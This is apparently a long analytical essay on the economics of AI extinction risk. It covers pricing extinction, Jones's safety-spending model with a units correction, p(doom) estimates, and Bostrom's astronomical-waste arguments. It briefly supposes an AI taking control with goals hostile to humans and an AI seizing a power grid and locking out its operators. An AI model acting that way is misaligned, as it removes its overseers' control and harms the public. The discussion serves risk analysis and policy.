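| Value of one life | Price of 8 billion deaths | Equivalent in depressions at $16.7 trillion |
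|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $400 trillion | 24 |
| $2 million | $16 quadrillion | about 960 |
| $6.1 million | $48.8 quadrillion | about 2,900 |

The value of a statistical life is a rate for small changes in risk, which is why the last price can be 100 times the wealth of the world, a sum nobody could pay. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and minister Andrew Leigh, makes the same point, that this value is not a market price for a unique life. At $6.1 million per statistical life, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth $48.8 billion, or $6.10 for each person alive, which people could pay.

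Mises Daily mocks the $600 trillion figure as "perhaps the greatest unintentional reductio ad absurdum" of its school of legal economics, and rejects putting dollar values on such things at all. The ranking of the asteroids is better evidence of absurdity than the size of the number, but the discount causes that ranking, and using a consistent value per life removes it. Rejecting dollar values altogether is harder, since even a budget of $4 million a year for watching asteroids implicitly puts a dollar value on reducing the risk.

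### Can wealth or output measure extinction?

World wealth is the market value of things people own, such as houses and company shares. A market price is what one living person would pay another for a little more of something. If everyone dies, there are no buyers or sellers, and the loss of property is not the main harm.

A disaster that destroyed all property but killed nobody would be exactly as bad as extinction if measured by lost wealth. This measure also leaves out most of what poor people stand to lose, because it excludes their future wages, and a person with debts and no assets would count as less than zero.

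Measuring the cost of extinction by total wealth also gives a lower figure as the danger grows. If investors became convinced that humanity would end next year, shares that pay dividends over decades would lose most of their value, and total wealth would collapse before anyone had died.

One reasonable interpretation of the $487 trillion is that it is roughly the most people could pay today, if they sold everything they had, to escape certain death. But they could lose more than they are able to pay. The average of this sum and Posner's has no clear meaning, since one is a value for property and the other is a value for lives. The two figures are close only because of Posner's discount, so they don't corroborate each other. At $2 million per life, his figure would be 49 times the world's wealth.

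Output has a different problem, which is that GDP is a flow per year, while extinction ends the flow. Leigh's lecture expresses the difference with a standard formula for social welfare:

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt.

Here u(c_t) is the welfare people get from consumption at time t, ρ is the discount rate, E is the expected value, and S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A depression lowers c_t until the economy recovers, whereas extinction sets S_t to 0 permanently and so removes all later welfare from the sum.

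The Playbook's figures would price a permanent depression above extinction. If world output stayed 15% lower forever, the loss would be $16.7 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 3%, which Posner used for a permanent loss of output from climate change, the total loss in today's money is $16.7 trillion ÷ 0.03, or about $557 trillion. The Playbook prices extinction at $543.5 trillion, although extinction would destroy all output, not just 15% of it. Its ratio compares one year of lost output with a stock of wealth. If both were measured by output, the price of extinction would be $3.7 quadrillion even without economic growth, about seven times the Playbook's figure.

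Even that larger sum, like any estimate based on output, would include only the income lost if humanity ended. It would leave out whatever else made people's lives worth living.

### When the expected loss has no finite value

Extinction is hard to price, and the economist Martin Weitzman argued that some catastrophes may have no finite price. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he derived what he called the dismal theorem. Under this theorem, the expected loss of welfare is infinite if extreme outcomes do not become improbable fast enough as they get worse.

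A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that each time people's consumption halves, the harm doubles, so the harm is 2 when half of today's consumption remains, 4 when a quarter remains, and 8 when an eighth remains. Now suppose that the chances of these outcomes are 10%, 5% and 2.5%, and that they keep halving in the same way. Each outcome adds 0.2 to the expected harm:

10% × 2 + 5% × 4 + 2.5% × 8 + … = 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + …

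The sum grows without limit. If the chances instead fall to a quarter at each step (10%, 2.5%, 0.625%), the terms are 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and so on, which add up to only 0.4. Economists say the first distribution has a "fat tail".

William Nordhaus, an economist known for his models of climate change, gave a simplified general version in a draft reply, Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*. Let c be consumption, and let the probability density near c = 0 be proportional to c^k, so that a smaller k means a fatter tail. Let a, which is greater than 1, measure aversion to risk, so that welfare is proportional to −c^(1−a) and falls without limit as c approaches zero. Expected welfare is then finite only if

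a < k + 2.

It is finite with a = 2.5 and k = 1.5 but infinite with a = 3.5 and k = 1. A fat tail alone therefore doesn't make it infinite, because the result also depends on how quickly the harm grows as consumption approaches zero.

Weitzman expected fat tails because nobody knows exactly how the climate works. Scientists have to estimate how strongly it responds to carbon dioxide, and limited data cannot rule out extreme values. This uncertainty fattens the tail even after they update their beliefs on new evidence. A similar argument seems at least as plausible for advanced AI, which has a much shorter history than the climate.

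Pricing a loss-of-control disaster as an infinite loss would make it impossible to weigh against other risks. A one-in-ten chance of the disaster and a one-in-a-billion chance would both have an infinite expected loss, and either would outweigh any amount of unemployment.

Nordhaus objects to both assumptions behind the theorem. He thinks it is unrealistic to assume that welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under Weitzman's assumption, people should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^20 or far smaller. Real societies accept tiny risks of catastrophe when prevention is ruinously expensive, just as individuals accept small risks of death. Nordhaus would therefore treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

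He also doubts that the tail is fat enough. He uses 400,000 years of data from an Antarctic ice core to argue that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C. In economic data from 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, he finds that output fell by more than half in about 1% of ten-year periods, which is often enough to be worrying. But he calculates that, with a tail like this, Weitzman's result would hold only if people were more averse to risk than economists normally observe.

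The objection about infinite harm also applies to AI, since it does not depend on what causes the disaster. The evidence about tails is less helpful. AI has no equivalent of the ice-core record for estimating the greatest damage a superintelligent system could do, and every economic disaster in Nordhaus's data left survivors, so the data cannot show how likely extinction is. Nordhaus concludes only that nobody has yet found a "loaded gun", and he names "robotic enslavement" among the remote possibilities that deserve attention. In *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Weitzman made a more modest claim than the theorem suggests, that under such conditions the value of insurance against catastrophe "could in theory" greatly raise the estimated cost of carbon emissions.

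Capping the harm, as Nordhaus suggests, makes comparison possible again, but the result depends on the cap. At the Playbook's $543.5 trillion, a 1% chance of extinction has an expected loss of $5.4 trillion, about a third of the cost of a depression that is certain to happen. At the $24 quadrillion that follows from Posner's full value of a life, the expected loss is $240 trillion, 14 times the cost of the depression. Market data cannot show which cap is right, because the two are based on different values for a life.

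### Sorting the recoverable scenarios

Dollar estimates work much better for bounded loss of control, where people are still around to bear the costs and rebuild. The scenarios that Stix and colleagues priced range from $3 billion for the theft to trillions for a conflict between the US and China. That gap is too wide for errors in the estimates to change the order. But the estimates cannot be used to rank the scenarios in the middle. The $13.3 trillion for paralysed infrastructure is the midpoint between $1.28 trillion, scaled up from Hurricane Sandy, and $25.4 trillion, scaled up from Hurricane Maria. The estimates for the economic dislocation, the milder pandemic, the conflict and the blackouts all fall within that range.

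The prices also do not all measure the same thing. The milder pandemic's price comes from estimates of the economic cost of COVID-19, while the deadlier one's is the number of deaths multiplied by $50,000. At $2 million per death, the deadlier pandemic would cost at least $4 quadrillion, more than seven times the Playbook's price for extinction. The estimate for the email tool assumes that one more American adult in 100 develops an anxiety disorder and counts $2,305 a year to treat each of them, but puts no value on how the anxiety feels. Dollar estimates are most reliable when the main loss is something people already buy and sell.

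In their blackout scenario, Stix and colleagues assume that between 5% and 15% of electricity demand in the US and the EU goes unmet for three months. At the lower end, the shortfall is about 82 million megawatt-hours, which at $10,000 each costs $820 billion. At the upper end the cost is $3.69 trillion, and the midpoint is about $2.26 trillion. The published calculation gives the lower cost as $0.82 billion, evidently a slip for $0.82 trillion, but readers can catch the mistake because the calculation includes every step. If a government thought AI control of the grid brought a one-in-1,000 annual chance of such a blackout, its expected loss at the midpoint would be about $2.3 billion a year, which it could compare with whatever the AI system saves.

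## Jones's calculation of what to spend against extinction

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones concluded that spending more than 1% of GDP every year to make extinction through AI less likely is typically justified, even if we care only about people already alive.

Jones's calculation starts from the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people each face a one-in-10,000 chance of dying in an accident, and each would pay $1,000 for a device that removes the danger. Together they would pay $10 million, and the devices would save one life on average. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life. Economists infer it from behaviour, such as the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs.

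At the roughly $10 million that American agencies commonly use, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person,

while American GDP per person is about $85,000 a year. At the $50,000 per life that Stix and colleagues took over from Posner, the same risk would be worth only $500. The larger sum is less strange than it looks, since it protects a remaining life of perhaps 40 years and people could pay it gradually. If the danger comes in 10 to 20 years, Jones reckons, 5 to 10% of income a year could be appropriate.

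He finds a precedent in COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans responded by cutting back their economic activity, which cost nearly 4% of GDP. That was only $3,400 per person for the year, while by the arithmetic above, avoiding a 0.3% risk is worth $30,000 per person. The precedent is limited because people could lower their own risk of infection by staying at home in 2020 but can't lower their own risk of extinction that way. Jones therefore expects AI laboratories and their customers to do too little if governments leave them alone, and asks whether to tax AI chips to fund safety research.

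### The three factors

In Jones's model, an average person divides an income y between consumption c and spending on safety x. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. Humanity then dies out with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If it survives, the rest of the person's life has a value V. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV, where c + x = y.

Here u(c) is the welfare from consumption and β discounts the future. At the best level of spending, the last dollar does as much good as it costs:

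u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV.

The left side is the welfare lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the welfare gained because that dollar makes survival slightly more likely. Multiplying both sides by x, dividing by u′(c)c and writing s for the share of income that goes to safety gives

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × Ṽ.

The first factor, η, is the effectiveness of spending, or the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second is the size of the risk. The third is the value of a life divided by a year's consumption. For a rough estimate, Jones sets η at 0.01 and the risk at 1%. A life worth $10 million is about 180 times the average American's annual consumption of $56,000, so the product is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

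His full calculation needs a rule for how the risk responds to money:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

The risk without any spending is δ₀, and φ is the fraction of it that money could remove. The constant α determines how fast the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. These values are not based on data, and Jones tries many others.

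### Baseline, variants and the runs with no spending

In Jones's baseline, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending (% of GDP a year) | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
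| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
| Danger comes in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Danger comes in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
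| Modest weight on future people | 29.5 | 0.56% |

The best share of GDP to spend can fall when spending is more effective. When spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, the best share is lower than in the baseline, because a smaller budget already achieves most of the reduction.

Jones also solved the model ten million times with randomly drawn assumptions. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the share of that risk that spending could remove from 0 to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs, at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%, and between the two in the remaining 1.8%.

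The runs with zero spending combine a low risk with money that does little to reduce it. Jones gives an approximate rule for them. Let ξ be the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T the length of the period in years, and WTP the amount people would pay to eliminate all of the removable risk, in years of income. Spending nothing is best when

ξ × T × WTP < 1.

In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3 and the best budget would be zero.

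The 8.1% is an average of the best budgets from runs with very different assumptions, where each budget is calculated as if that run's assumptions were known to be true. A government doesn't know which assumptions are true and has to choose one budget for all of them, so the average is not quite a recommendation for it. It may reasonably spend something even though zero would be best in a third of the runs.

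### Ten years of benefits and one year of costs

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the value of life it assumes. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs 1.58 years of income and lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point. Jones values a reduction of one full percentage point at about 1.2 years of income, after discounting and adjusting for people being ten years older. A third of a point is therefore worth about 0.4 years of income, so the programme costs almost four times what it is worth to the people who pay for it.

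The likely cause is a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. The model counts ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but it expresses the value of life in single years of income and compares this with the cost of the spending as if the whole period lasted one year. The rule for zero spending has the same problem, because T multiplies the benefit but not the cost. If the cost also covers ten years, T cancels out and the baseline result falls from 3 to 0.3, so the best amount to spend is zero.

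The next table shows solutions to Jones's equation at different levels of risk, first as he wrote it and then with ten years of costs. He did not publish the figures in the right-hand column or the middle-column figures for 5% and 10%.

| Extinction risk over ten years | Best spending, Jones's equation | Best spending, ten years of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0 |
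| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | about 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | about 40% | 15.8% |

With the full cost included, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%, not 0.24%, and the 15.8% figure applies to a risk of 10%. The best level of spending also falls to zero in every variant in the earlier table except the last, which gives modest weight to future people. In that variant, the best spending against a 1% risk is still about 5% of GDP.

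This correction doesn't change the $100,000, because that figure measures only what people would pay to eliminate the whole risk. It also has little bearing on small projects. On Jones's curve, the first dollar is only moderately more productive than later ones, but the first few research programmes in a neglected field might reduce the risk unusually cheaply. If $1 billion lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million, each American would gain $10 worth of safety. Across more than 300 million people, the project would be worth over $3 billion, more than three times its cost, even with a total risk of 1%.

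### A recession on the same scale

If future people have no weight, a 10% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 10% of the population, because either way each person has a 10% chance of dying. Jones (2023) makes this comparison in *The A.I. Dilemma* and adds that many people feel the two should not count the same. Weighing deaths this way ignores whether humanity recovers, so it doesn't distinguish existential from non-existential risks.

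Suppose, as an invented example, that AI causes a recession that lowers GDP by 4% for two years before the economy fully recovers. The loss is 2 × 4% × $85,000, or $6,800 per person. A 1% chance of extinction costs $100,000 per person, about 15 times as much. The two losses are equal when the chance of extinction is 0.068%, or roughly one in 1,500. If the recession is only 50% likely, the break-even chance of extinction falls to about one in 3,000.

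The calculation assumes that everyone loses 4% of their income, as Jones's single average person would. In a real recession, some people lose their jobs and most keep them. The difference matters because, in Jones's formula for welfare, each further loss of income hurts more than the one before. For someone on an average income, losing 80% of it does 96 times as much harm as losing 4%. The table below applies the formula to three versions of the illustration, assuming that everyone starts with the same income.

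| Who loses income for two years | Fall in GDP | Equally bad fall in everyone's income | Equally bad chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone loses 4% | 4% | 4% | 0.07% |
| One person in 20 loses 80% | 4% | 17% | 0.28% |
| One person in 20 loses 80%, and the others receive it | 0 | 14% | 0.24% |

The last row, where others gain what the replaced workers lose, is perhaps closest to what people fear from automation. Because the gains offset the losses, the harm doesn't show up on a scale based on average income. The 2025 model also can't represent job losses, because people in it receive income without working. Including the distribution of losses reduces the ratio from about 15 to less than 4 in this example, but doesn't reverse the comparison with a 1% chance of extinction.

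### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

AI could also make people much richer, and Jones's 2023 paper weighs this gain against the risk of extinction. In its simpler model, a society decides how long to run an AI system that raises consumption by a rate g each year and carries a yearly probability δ of killing everyone. It should continue until

v(c) = g / δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at $250,000 and consumption at around $40,000, so v is currently about 6. Suppose that the AI raises consumption by 10% a year with a 1% yearly risk. The ratio g/δ is then 10, and society should run the system until v has risen from 6 to 10.

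How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly the benefits of extra consumption diminish. If welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, each doubling adds the same amount of welfare. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefits diminish faster (with a risk-aversion parameter of 2 instead of 1), it should stop after 4.5 years, at a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio of growth to risk (g/δ) falls to 5 and society should never start.

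These answers are for an average American, and Jones notes that poorer people might choose differently. With a risk-aversion parameter of 2, his formula is v(c) = 7c − 1, where c is 1 at average American consumption. Someone who consumes half the average has a v of 2.5 and would accept the 2% yearly risk that the average person refuses. Someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would refuse even the 1% risk. The same AI system can therefore be worth the risk for a poor person but not for a rich one, even if both understand the odds.

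In a second model, the danger comes all at once. With a parameter of 2 and growth of 10% a year, society should accept a risk of extinction of up to 4.9%, and even infinite consumption raises this limit only to 7.1%. But if AI also halves ordinary mortality, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit rises to 29%. This is because longer lives are a gain in the same unit as the lives at risk, and extra years lose value more slowly than extra consumption does.

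*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) uses a similar method but reaches much more cautious limits on the acceptable risk of extinction. A benevolent planner decides whether to develop AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. If the AI takes control and shares human goals, consumption grows by 30% a year, compared with 1.75% without the AI. If it doesn't share them, everyone dies immediately. With a yearly discount rate of 3% and a risk-aversion parameter of 1.5, the planner should accept at most a 0.28% chance of extinction. The limit rises to 45% if the parameter is 1 and falls to about one in 87,000 if it is 2.

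Part of the gap between these limits and Jones's comes from the value of a year of life. Growiec and Prettner's formula requires a level of consumption at which life is no better than death. Their published results are consistent with starting consumption about 47,000 times that level, which would mean life becomes worthless only at around a dollar a year. With a parameter of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's calculation. Changing only this value to six raises the planner's limit from 0.28% to about 16%.

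Few people would accept a 16% chance of extinction in return for faster growth. One explanation is that economists estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks to individuals, while people also care about the survival of humanity. Growiec and Prettner mention an evolutionary version of this idea, in which people can offset their own mortality by having children, but not if everyone dies at once. Humanity may therefore have reason to be more cautious than individuals are with their own lives. Including this concern would give extinction extra weight even without counting future generations. But nobody has observed a market in which people pay to reduce the risk of extinction, so economists would have to measure that weight in some other way.

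Growiec and Prettner also ask what the planner would pay to eliminate the danger if society can't stop AI. With a parameter of 1, the planner would give up as much as 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. That would leave an eighth of consumption, but at the assumed growth rate of 30% a year, consumption would return to its initial level in seven or eight years. The 87.5% is the most the planner would pay for complete safety, and the calculation has no equivalent of Jones's effectiveness term to show whether spending could achieve it.

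They infer from such figures that the world spends far too little on safety research, citing an estimate that it spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has surely risen since, but even 0.1% of American GDP would be about $27 billion a year. A gap this large makes it plausible that some good projects lacked money, but it doesn't make it plausible that 10% or more of consumption would be well spent.

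### Why the budgets interact

Jones calculates a budget for one danger, but governments face several at once. In *Averting Catastrophes*, the economists Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed that assessing large dangers one at a time can be a mistake, because preventing all of them may not be the best policy even if preventing each one is worth more than it costs.

In the simplest example, two future catastrophes will each halve consumption unless society prevents them. Facing both, people would give up 40% of their consumption, now and later, to prevent one. Suppose preventing each costs 35%. Each project is then worth its cost when considered alone, but the best policy is to prevent exactly one. Society's welfare is −5 if it prevents neither, −4.62 if it prevents one and −4.73 if it prevents both (welfare is negative by construction, so numbers closer to zero are better).

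Paying for the first project makes people poorer today, so the second takes money they need more. They would give up 40% to prevent one of the two catastrophes, but 60% rather than 80% to prevent both. Once they have paid for one, preventing the other is worth only a third of what remains (0.20 out of 0.60), which is less than the 35% it costs. The dangers also affect each other before anyone pays for anything. If only one catastrophe threatened, people would give up 33% to prevent it. The presence of the other raises this to 40%, because a further loss would hurt a poorer society more.

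A programme costing 15.8% of GDP is large enough for these effects to matter. It would leave less for unemployment insurance and retraining, and make every dollar lost in a recession more painful. At 0.1% of GDP the effects are tiny, so governments can assess each project on its own.

The 2015 paper deals with catastrophes that reduce consumption. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* explains that deaths need separate treatment because a fall in consumption takes away only part of a person's welfare, while death takes all of it. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2019) priced deaths with the value of a statistical life. They found that avoiding major pandemics is worth 10% or more of annual consumption, and that the risk of a pandemic makes people willing to pay significantly more for protection against economic disasters.

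Extinction also has an effect in the opposite direction. If humanity dies out before a recession would have begun, whatever it spent on preventing that recession was wasted. A 1% chance of earlier extinction therefore lowers the expected benefit of preventing the recession by 1%, which hardly matters for most decisions, but a 50% chance would halve the expected benefit of many long-term economic policies.

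### Where the probability comes from

The probability that AI causes extinction is the least certain number in all these calculations. Published estimates of it differ by a factor of thousands, whereas economists' estimates of the value of a statistical life differ by a factor of perhaps two or three.

Jones deliberately chose a low benchmark of 1% for existential risk. He cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, published in 2024, of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded, and the mean was above 10%. The wording alone could double the median, which suggests that many respondents had no firm number in mind.

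Forecasters tend to give lower figures. In March 2026 the mean forecast on Metaculus was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about three percentage points. Its forecasts may be too optimistic, because nobody could collect points for correctly predicting extinction. Ord has attributed about ten percentage points to AI over the same period. A group of "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 0.38%. Among prominent AI researchers, Yann LeCun puts the chance below 0.01%, Geoffrey Hinton at about 50%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95%.

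These numbers can't be used directly in Jones's model, which needs the risk over roughly the next ten years, because they cover the whole century and don't show when the risk falls. If the three percentage points on Metaculus are spread evenly until 2100, the risk per decade is about 0.4%. If they all fall in the next ten years, it is 3%. With ten years of costs in the equation, the best budget is zero at a risk of 0.4% and almost 3% of GDP at a risk of 3%.

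Splitting the probability into steps can at least reveal where people disagree. Growiec and Prettner use

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Here p₁ is the chance that AI able to outperform people at all valuable work arrives, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes control. The chance that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start is p₃, and p₄ is the chance that they come to conflict later and nobody can correct them. If all four are 50%, the total is 19%. The total is almost the same if such AI is certain to arrive, p₂ and p₃ are 30%, and p₄ is 50%. The risk then depends entirely on what happens after the AI arrives, rather than partly on whether it arrives.

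However, even the steps are guesses. Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates for them, and chose values to match the totals that well-known people had given. The matches are sometimes loose. They describe a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of later extinction as LeCun's low estimate, but together these make about 2%, at least 200 times the figure LeCun gave. They calculate that these chances would justify paying at least 10% of consumption a year.

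A columnist at Talking Points Memo rejects the whole exercise. He argues that people in AI laboratories have no ability or framework to assign probabilities to these events, and that most know little about the fields from which they expect the disaster to come. He accepts that extinction is a real risk but would rather discuss dangers that people can picture, such as an AI system seizing the electrical grid of the Pacific Northwest and locking out its operators. His objection has some merit against a number like 27%, which implies a precision that nobody has. But without any probability, it is hard to see how a government could decide whether to spend nothing, $1 million or $100 billion.

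The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, doesn't know how likely extinction is, but he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for AI safety because the stakes are so high. He reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives on average. That figure is correct if the probability falls by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.9%. Cutting a 5% risk by 0.1% of itself would save about 400,000. His argument depends on how much the risk falls rather than on its total size, but nobody has measured either.

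The calculation can also start from a budget and find the reduction in risk that would justify it. Spending 0.1% of American GDP for ten years costs $850 per person. If a life is valued at $10 million, this is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.0085 percentage points, or about one in 12,000. For someone who puts the risk at 0.01%, the money would have to eliminate 85% of it, compared with about 0.17% for someone who puts the risk at 5%.

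## Bostrom's two calculations: future people and people now alive

Jones's baseline counts extinction only as the deaths of people already alive. Extinction weighs far more on a common scale if the people who would never be born also count, and Nick Bostrom has done the calculation both ways. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), and again in 2013, he counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that reducing existential risk should take priority over almost everything else. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he counted only people who already exist and found that launching superintelligence soon could be worth a high risk of extinction.

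On an impersonal view, a good life adds value to the world no matter who lives it, so it is a loss if that life never begins. On a person-affecting view, only people who exist or will exist anyway can gain or lose, so extinction is bad only because it harms the people it kills.

### Parfit's comparison

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would say the greater difference is between peace and the war with survivors, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

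With today's population of 8 billion, the war with survivors would kill 7.92 billion people, and total war would kill 80 million more. If only these deaths count, going from peace to the war with survivors is 99 times as bad as going from that war to extinction. But Parfit pointed out that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and the survivors' descendants could live throughout that time.

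Bostrom turned this into a number. If a billion people at a time can live on Earth for a billion years, and each lives for about 100 years, the planet has room for

10^9 × 10^9 ÷ 100 = 10^16 lives.

Once these lives count, going from the war with survivors to extinction is over a million times as bad as going from peace to the war with survivors. This is Bostrom's most cautious estimate, since it leaves out space travel and minds that run on computers. He estimates at least 10^34 years of human life with space travel, and at least 10^54 years, or 10^52 lives of ordinary length, if software copies of human brains are included as well.

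Even a tiny reduction in risk is then worth a great deal. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point saves 10^-8 × 10^16 lives on average, or 100 million. Bostrom writes that if the estimate of 10^52 lives has just a 1% chance of being right, lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. That equals 10^20 lives, but his figures give 10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20, or 10^30.

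In 2003 he had used the same reasoning to compare safety with speed. Every year that humanity delays settling the galaxy wastes energy that could have supported people, but galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a small share of it. He concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify delaying technological progress by more than 10 million years.

### What remains of ordinary harms

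Suppose AI takes the jobs of 100 million clerks, and unemployment lowers each clerk's quality of life by a tenth for five years. Health economists measure such losses in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. Each clerk loses half a QALY, so together they lose 50 million. The table shows what chance of extinction would be equally bad, counting every year of life lost as one QALY.

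| Whose lives count | Years of life at stake | Equally bad chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive, with 40 years left each | 3.2 × 10^11 | one in 6,400 |
| Future people on Earth | 10^18 | one in 20 billion |
| Future people in space, including software minds | 10^54 | one in 2 × 10^46 |

If only people now alive count, either harm could be greater. Someone who puts the risk of extinction below one in 10,000, as Yann LeCun does, should consider the lost jobs the greater harm. But if future people on Earth also count, even a one-in-10,000 chance is two million times the break-even chance. Even if all 8 billion people lost half a QALY each from the economic harm, a one-in-250-million chance of extinction would be as bad.

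This is the reasoning behind maxipok, the rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Bostrom offers it as an aid to setting priorities, because altruism is limited and should go where it does the most good. He suggests that even saving a billion lives would matter less for its direct benefit than for its side effects on existential risk. In this calculation, job losses caused by AI matter mainly if they make something like a world war or a reckless race between developers more likely, because the suffering of the unemployed counts, but too little to affect any decision.

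The calculation assumes that good lives have positive value, that their value adds up, and that it doesn't matter when people live or whether they already exist. Bostrom presents these as simplifying assumptions and does not defend them. He also mentions a view that doesn't need them. The philosopher Robert Adams describes the future of humanity as a vast project that people share and owe some loyalty to. This view gives a reason to prevent extinction without adding up lives, but it provides no measure of how much the project matters relative to anything else.

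### How long humanity would last

Humanity may not survive for the billion years that Earth could remain habitable. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that calculations like Bostrom's greatly overestimate the value of reducing risk now, because they neglect the dangers of later centuries.

In a simple version of his argument, each century that humanity survives has a value v, and each carries the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is

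v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r.

If r is 20%, this comes to four centuries' worth of value, far less than the ten million centuries in a billion years. Eliminating this century's risk entirely raises the total to five, a gain of only one century. If the value of a century grows steadily (v, 2v, 3v and so on), eliminating this century's risk is worth v/r, or five times the value of the present century, which is large but not astronomical. Greater pessimism also makes safety less valuable in this version, since someone who thinks the risk per century is 100 times higher should value eliminating this century's risk 100 times less.

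Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point is also harder to achieve than it sounds. For humanity to have even that small a chance of lasting a billion years, the risk per century would have to average less than about two in a million over ten million centuries.

These results depend on the risk staying constant. Suppose instead that it is 20% this century but one in 10,000 per century afterwards. A civilisation that survived this century would then last another 10,000 centuries on average, so eliminating this century's risk would add an expected 2,000 centuries. Bostrom gives reasons to expect such a fall: no disaster on a single planet could destroy a civilisation with self-sustaining space colonies, fewer dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, and superintelligent advisers could help people foresee threats. Thorstad doubts that the evidence supports such a large and lasting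 fall, and Bostrom's reasons depend on technologies that don't exist yet. The astronomical value of safety today therefore depends on an untestable forecast about distant centuries.

Without this fall in risk, ordinary harms matter somewhat more. With 8 billion people in every century, a future worth four centuries contains 3.2 trillion years of life, only ten times the years that people now alive stand to lose. The 100 million lost jobs would be as bad as a one-in-64,000 chance of extinction.

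### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

Another objection is that if the stakes can be as high as 10^52 lives, remote possibilities dominate every choice, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Imagine a donor with $1 billion who can either save 200,000 lives with cheap medicine or fund a scheme that has a one-in-10^20 chance of preventing extinction. If 10^16 lives are at stake, the scheme saves 0.0001 lives on average, and the medicine is far better. If 10^52 lives are at stake, the scheme saves 10^32 on average. Even a donor who gives the larger estimate only a one-in-10^26 chance of being right should expect the scheme to save a million lives on average, and so should choose it over the medicine.

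One way to avoid this problem is to put an upper limit on how good the future can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) illustrates the appeal of a limit with a world where, at any time, a hundred billion wonderfully happy people live in peace and freedom on a restored Earth. It seems wrong to exchange this world for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. If the best possible future were worth no more than a trillion lives, the donor's scheme would save about a hundred-millionth of a life. But the result depends on where the limit is set, as it does with Nordhaus's cap on the harm from a catastrophe.

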